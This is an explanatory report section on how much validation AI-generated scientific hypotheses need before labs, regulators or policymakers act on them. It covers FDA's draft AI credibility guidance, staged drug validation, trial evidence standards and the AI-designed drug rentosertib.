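Controlling the false discovery rate limits how many wrong hypotheses an assistant passes on, but someone still has to decide how much more evidence each hypothesis needs before a laboratory, a hospital or a government acts on it. Validation means checking a hypothesis against evidence that the assistant did not produce or select. Drug regulators have published detailed advice on validating AI models, but most of it applies only after researchers have found a candidate drug.

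### How FDA's draft guidance grades risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance document, describes how a company can show that an AI model is credible enough to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

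1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering that question and whether other evidence will also count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

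Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong, including how severe and probable the harm is.

The guidance applies these ratings to two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model risk is high because influence and consequence are both high. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, and someone sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

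An AI system checks from images whether each vial of Drug B contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

Independent evidence lowers model risk, even if the model is no better and the possible harm is the same, because the decision depends less on the model. The same applies to AI-generated hypotheses. If a hospital gives patients a drug because an AI assistant ranked it first, the ranking has a high influence on the decision, but it hardly matters once the drug has succeeded in animals and in a small trial. The additional evidence has to be independent, and a second language model's opinion seldom is.

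The fourth step requires a description of the model, its training data and the reasons for choosing the model. The data should be relevant, accurate, complete and traceable, and FDA may ask for much more detail about a high-risk model than a low-risk one. A team using an assistant built on a commercial language model could seldom describe the model's training data this way, so the team would have to rely more on testing the output.

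### Where the drug rules stop

The draft guidance excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to Co-Scientist's proposal of KIRA6 for leukaemia or to a laboratory's decision to test the compound. It would apply if a company used the same assistant to select trial participants or to analyse a safety study for FDA. The exclusion makes sense for false hypotheses, because later studies test the drug itself, regardless of how it was found. Those studies don't help when an assistant wrongly ranks a good candidate low, because that drug never reaches a regulator.

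The guidance is also not binding, and FDA has been slow to finalise it. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft at the end of June 2026, as did the FDA entry in a government database in late July.

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten short principles, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. They call for a clear context of use, validation proportionate to risk, and traceable records of data and analytical decisions. They also recommend assessing the complete system, including how people and the AI work together. This could reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss, such as specialists approving whatever the model ranks first.

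Law firms differ on how binding these principles are. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) calls traceable, suitable data a "mandatory" prerequisite, while Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) says adoption is voluntary. Jones Day's reading fits the principles document better, since the document presents them as a foundation for developing good practice. Jones Day also says the principles cover early research, but the document lists the nonclinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing phases and does not mention discovery.

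Other rules fill some of the gaps. Crowell & Moring point to ICH M15, a January 2026 international guideline on using models in drug development, which expressly covers AI. However, Simmons & Simmons expect most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle to fall outside the EU's requirements for high-risk AI (*The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, 2026).

Binding rules can apply to AI even when they don't mention it. In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write drug specifications and production procedures. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*, company representatives allegedly said they had not known about a requirement because the AI tool had not flagged it. FDA treated the failure to review the documents as a violation of existing manufacturing law. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical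 Manufacturing* (2026) reports that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must now clear any AI output, but that FDA has not said how thorough this review must be. The review would add little protection if that person lacked the time or knowledge to find the errors.

Funders and journals are mainly trying to cope with a flood of AI-written text. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, which developed Co-Scientist, says that organisations often ban peer reviewers from using AI, but many use it secretly. The UK's Medical Research Council has reintroduced interviews for shortlisted grant applicants. The essay also suggests that researchers publish short records of the prompts and outputs behind their key insights. The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected papers confirmed to contain fabricated references. These measures can expose careless use of AI, but they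 do not test whether a hypothesis is true.

### Ideas to test and data used as evidence

Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, proposes judging each use of AI in omics (the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules) by whether an unnoticed AI error could lead to a false discovery. That depends largely on whether researchers will test the output or treat it as evidence. The criterion applies at any stage of research, including discovery.

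AI-generated data needs stricter checks than AI-generated suggestions for experiments, because the data replaces the test that would have caught a mistake. Suppose a model picks 50 proteins out of a million for laboratory testing, and some of its reasons are hallucinations. The experiments will show that those proteins do not work. Burger compares the loss to following a poor student's hunch, which wastes time and money but does not put a false conclusion into the literature. If the model instead generates measurements that researchers analyse as if they were real, an error can reach their conclusions without any experiment to catch it.

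The same AI output can need more validation for one use than for another. In spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a piece of tissue, AI models can fill in the many missing measurements. *From descriptive to generative* warns that the generated values can reflect quirks of the measurement as well as biology, and calls for independent validation before anyone interprets them as discoveries. A scientist takes little risk by using a generated value to decide which gene to measure next, but a large risk by publishing it as a finding.

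Errors can also enter while AI processes real data. Burger told ScienceAlert that this is the more common problem, because AI can amplify or distort a genuine signal during a long chain of computation without producing an obvious fake. Robin, for example, generates a list of drugs as ideas, but it also analyzes the results, and that analysis is evidence. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* advises scientists to treat AI suggestions as directions for follow-up and not to use language models to produce statistical results during exploration.

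Adrien (2026) explains on the website Techno-Science that, in a study comparing sick patients with healthy ones, adding AI-generated patients to the sick group would be very risky because a hallucination could misrepresent the disease. Adding generated healthy controls is safer. Burger reasons that hallucinations there should make the control group more varied, which makes a real difference harder to detect without making a false one more likely. Models also have far more data on healthy people to learn from.

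This argument has two weak points. First, generated controls can make a study look larger than it is. Suppose a study has ten patients and ten real controls, and a model trained only on those ten controls generates 90 more. The new controls contain no new information about healthy people, but a standard statistical test will treat them as 90 extra volunteers and underestimate the uncertainty. With a nominal 5% error rate, the test would find a false difference about 15% of the time. A model trained on thousands of other controls would do better, provided those people and measurements resemble the ones in the study. Burger's argument depends on the stated assumption that the generated data are not obviously biased.

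In safety studies, missing a real difference can be more dangerous than reporting a false one. If a study is checking whether drug X damages the liver, an overly varied control group could hide the damage. Burger's rule guards against false discoveries, so safety studies need a stricter rule that also guards against missing real harm.

His tolerance of untested ideas also has a limit, because he assumes that testing them takes only time and money. In a clinical trial, patients bear the harm if an idea is wrong.

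### Five stages for a proposed treatment

Hazra and Anandaram (2026), in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, review methods for finding new uses for existing drugs and conclude that a high predicted rank is not evidence that a drug works. Of the eight representative prediction methods they summarise, three had support from patient or population data, and one of these was the only method with experimental support. Most of the other five had mainly been compared with other data on a computer. The summary lists no randomised trial for any of the eight.

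For the proposal that drug X slows disease Y, each stage of validation can catch an error that the earlier ones miss.

A source check, as described earlier, catches fabricated, unsupported and retracted citations, but not false findings that the assistant has cited accurately.

Independent reanalysis catches coding errors, altered data and results that depend on one questionable choice. Another team should start from the raw data and write its own code. It should also have the assistant's execution logs, to see what the assistant tried and discarded. The team should also analyze a second dataset, where one exists, to rule out a coincidence in the first.

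Researchers sometimes use health records to test a proposed drug, by comparing patients who happened to take it with patients who did not. Hazra and Anandaram describe a study that checked drugs proposed by generative AI in two separate databases. These comparisons can include thousands of people, but those who take the drug may be younger, richer or healthier to begin with. Checking a second database can rule out a fluke in the first, but both may have the same bias.

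A replicated assay with controls catches chance results and measurement faults. One control should receive no drug, and another should receive a drug already known to work, so the laboratory can tell a failed drug from a failed assay. Repeating the test in several cell lines would also show whether an effect is specific to one of them, as KIRA6's may be. Repeating it in a second laboratory helps guard against contaminated cells or an unusual local procedure.

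Animal and organoid tests catch drugs that work on isolated cells but fail in conditions closer to those in the body. Animal tests can show that a drug breaks down before it reaches its target or poisons another organ. Organoids can show how human tissue responds, but they usually lack a blood supply and any connection to other organs. As Hazra and Anandaram stress, a drug must also change its target's activity in the right direction at a dose patients can take, and a map of related proteins shows neither the direction nor the dose.

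FDA is expanding the types of evidence that can count at this stage. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* describes a September 2026 rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies in drug regulations with "nonclinical" studies, which include cell assays, organ chips and computer models. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless FDA withdraws it after significant objections. A separate draft from March 2026 recommends judging a non-animal method by its context of use, relevance to human biology, technical reliability and fitness for that purpose.

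These changes could reduce animal use and speed up testing, but they also make Burger's distinction between ideas and evidence more important. A computer model that replaces a toxicity test produces evidence rather than ideas about which test to run. The FDA acknowledges that animals may still be necessary where harm arises from interactions between organs.

A controlled trial identifies drugs that pass every earlier test but don't help patients. Because many patients improve, or stop getting worse, without treatment, the trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who receive a placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from chance differences, and keeping doctors and patients unaware of who receives which prevents their hopes from affecting the results. The trial should measure something patients care about, such as survival or the ability to breathe, because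 a drug can improve a blood marker without changing the course of the disease.

### One trial or two

US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations before FDA can approve a drug as effective. FDA historically took this to mean two trials, but since 1997 the law has explicitly allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, a draft from June 2026 appears to broaden the circumstances in which one trial is enough. The confirmatory evidence can include biological mechanisms, early trials and results from similar drugs. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* is more cautious and says the draft does not explicitly endorse a single trial as the default.

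Confirmatory evidence would need to be stronger if fewer of the drugs being tested worked. Suppose that 20% of drugs entering their final trials work, that a trial detects 90% of those, and that it wrongly passes 2.5% of the others. Of the drugs that passed one trial, 10% would be ineffective, compared with 0.3% of those that passed two. If only 5% of the drugs entering trials worked, perhaps because AI had produced many weak candidates, the figures would be 35% after one trial and 1.4% after two.

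To replace the second trial fully, the confirmatory evidence would have to be 36 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that does not (90% divided by 2.5%). Mechanistic evidence from careful experiments might come close to that ratio, but a mechanism that an AI assistant assembled from the literature would not, because an assistant can write a plausible mechanism for almost any drug.

### A drug designed with AI reaches phase III

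Rentosertib shows how long it takes to move through the last of these stages. Insilico Medicine is developing the drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but do not reverse it.

Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes two main roles for AI. One program prioritised the protein TNIK as a target, and another generated and optimised a molecule to block it. The company also used AI to predict the trials' outcomes. These are specialised biology and chemistry tools, so the drug's progress is only indirect evidence about assistants that write proposals from the literature.

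A phase IIa trial of rentosertib in 71 patients measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, especially since the benefit seemed to increase with the dose. But the patients were divided among the placebo and at least two doses, so each group averaged fewer than 24. The trial was also designed mainly to test safety, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026).

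That announcement also reports that six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, all gave lower ages after treatment. All six used data from the same 42 patients, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six separate studies would be. A lower estimated age also does not show that a patient will live longer.

The phase III trial is a better test of whether the drug works. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo, and measure the yearly decline in their forced vital capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September. Each patient will take part for 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, even if all goes well. The company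 says it took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical work.

Even a clear success for one AI-designed drug would not show how often such drugs work, because a success rate must also count the drugs that companies dropped.

Repurposed drugs can also disappoint in trials despite their known safety records, as binimetinib's phase II results in leukaemia show.

### Minimum checks for three uses

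The table separates what US drug rules require or recommend from what the evidence on AI-generated hypotheses suggests. The entries in the last column are inferences, and no regulator has adopted them as a set.

| Use | From rules | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cheap assay | No AI-specific check in FDA's draft guidance, which excludes drug discovery | Check the references that the main argument depends on. Search for earlier failures. Choose the controls and define a positive result in advance. |
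| Starting a human trial | Binding: informed consent, ethics review, and an application to FDA with nonclinical safety data. Draft guidance: a credibility plan if AI output supports the application. | Have another team reanalyse the data. Replicate the assay in a second laboratory. Show that a tolerable dose reaches the target. Ask a specialist to argue why the drug would fail. |
| Informing public policy | Binding: substantial evidence before FDA approves a drug. FDA's AI guidance does not cover general health recommendations. | Check every reference. Have another team repeat the analysis. Require a controlled trial in people like those affected. Monitor the results after the policy starts. |

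A human trial requires enough evidence to justify the risk to the participants, but not proof that the drug works, because the purpose of the trial is to find that out. An assistant's rating adds very little to that evidence, so a proposal from a highly rated assistant should face the same tests as one from a researcher.

Public policy needs the most evidence because a recommendation can reach millions of healthy people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A source check would have caught the nonexistent studies in the MAHA report, but it would not have shown whether the report's recommendations would improve children's health. When a controlled trial is impossible, for instance because a policy affects a whole country at once, the best substitute is several studies with different weaknesses. If people who chose the treatment did better, and so did regions that introduced it earlier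 for unrelated reasons, a single bias is less likely to explain both results.

Passing the checks for one use does not qualify a proposal, or the assistant behind it, for another. FDA similarly warns in its database of non-animal testing methods that accepting a method in one review does not amount to general approval, according to National Law Review. A laboratory that plans to discard thousands of low-ranked drugs is relying on the assistant in a new way, and should first test a random sample of the rejects.

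### Ideas outrun tests

Google DeepMind argues that AI agents have made hypotheses abundant and easy to produce, while testing remains slow. The company has an interest in this argument, since more public money for testing would make Co-Scientist's output more useful. But it is probably right about biology. Blekhman's *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics* describes a model that predicted which DNA changes in people with congenital heart disease would alter how their DNA folds. The predictions came quickly, but confirming them in engineered stem cells took years.

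More hypotheses can still help a laboratory that can't run more tests, if the assistant can rank them with some accuracy. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 proposals a year and the assistant's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with true merit. The top 50 of 100 proposals would average 0.28 standard deviations above the pool mean. The top 50 of 10,000 would average about 1.0 above it, as long as the larger pool is of the same quality. If the correlation were zero, the extra 9,900 proposals would take time to read without improving the selection.

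Google DeepMind wants governments to open public laboratories to researchers with AI-generated hypotheses and to invest in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them. Robots can run more experiments at once and work through the night, but cells still need time to grow, and automation doesn't shorten a 52-week trial.

Validation is much less of a bottleneck in mathematics because a computer can check some proofs completely. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the software verifies every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and many proofs are not yet in formal language. Thang Luong, who leads Google DeepMind's work on an AI system for proofs, warns of "proof indigestion" if AI produces results faster than people can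 review them. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues contrast formal proof checking with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. No software can verify that a drug works, because that depends on facts about the body that nobody has measured yet.

### When waiting costs lives

Lighter checks are easiest to justify before a cheap experiment, because the experiment tests the hypothesis better than most earlier checks could. Hazra and Anandaram propose a long series of checks that includes mapping the mechanism, judging whether it is causal, reviewing toxicity and consulting specialists. For a test that takes a week, this could take more effort than it saves. It could also reject good candidates for bad reasons. The best-scoring drug pair in GPT-4's breast cancer experiment was proposed with a mistaken mechanism, so a strict review of mechanisms might have rejected it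 before anyone tested it.

Delay can also cost lives later on. People with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis lose lung function while they wait, and if rentosertib works, each extra year before approval denies them a benefit. Whether a further check is worth the wait depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the drug works, D the benefit lost to the delay if it does, H the harm from using it if it does not, and s the share of ineffective drugs that the check would stop. The check does more good than harm on average if:

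(1 − p) × s × H > p × D

If a check stops 90% of ineffective drugs, the delay is worthwhile at p = 5% as long as D is less than about 17 times H. At p = 30%, the limit is about twice H, and at p = 80%, about a fifth of H. The case for skipping a check is therefore much better for a drug with strong evidence than for a new proposal from an assistant. The formula leaves out effective drugs that the check would wrongly reject, and including them would lower all three limits.

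Opponents of lighter checks can also point out that trials compete for patients. Anyone enrolled in a trial of a useless drug is unavailable for a trial of a better one, and a rare disease may have only a few hundred suitable patients. If AI increases the number of candidate drugs and lowers the share that work, lighter checks would fill trials with ineffective drugs and delay those that could help. Approving an ineffective drug can do further damage, because patients may abandon a treatment that works and researchers may stop looking for new ones.

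These arguments support light checks before cell experiments and full checks before patients take a drug outside a trial. Deciding whether to start a trial is harder, particularly for a fatal disease without good treatments, where patients may reasonably accept more uncertainty. Even then, skipping the reanalysis or the second assay to save a few weeks makes little sense when the trial will take years.

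Cutting delays that produce no evidence saves time without weakening any check. In June 2026, the US government proposed a pilot programme to shorten the start-up of first-in-human trials. The FDA is also trying out real-time trials, in which its scientists see results as they emerge. Normally they wait for the company to collect, analyse and submit the results, which can delay regulatory action by years. AstraZeneca and Amgen are already running such trials in two cancers. Seeing results as they arrive makes it tempting to stop a trial when they look good by chance, so the rules for ending it early need to be set before the first patient enrols.
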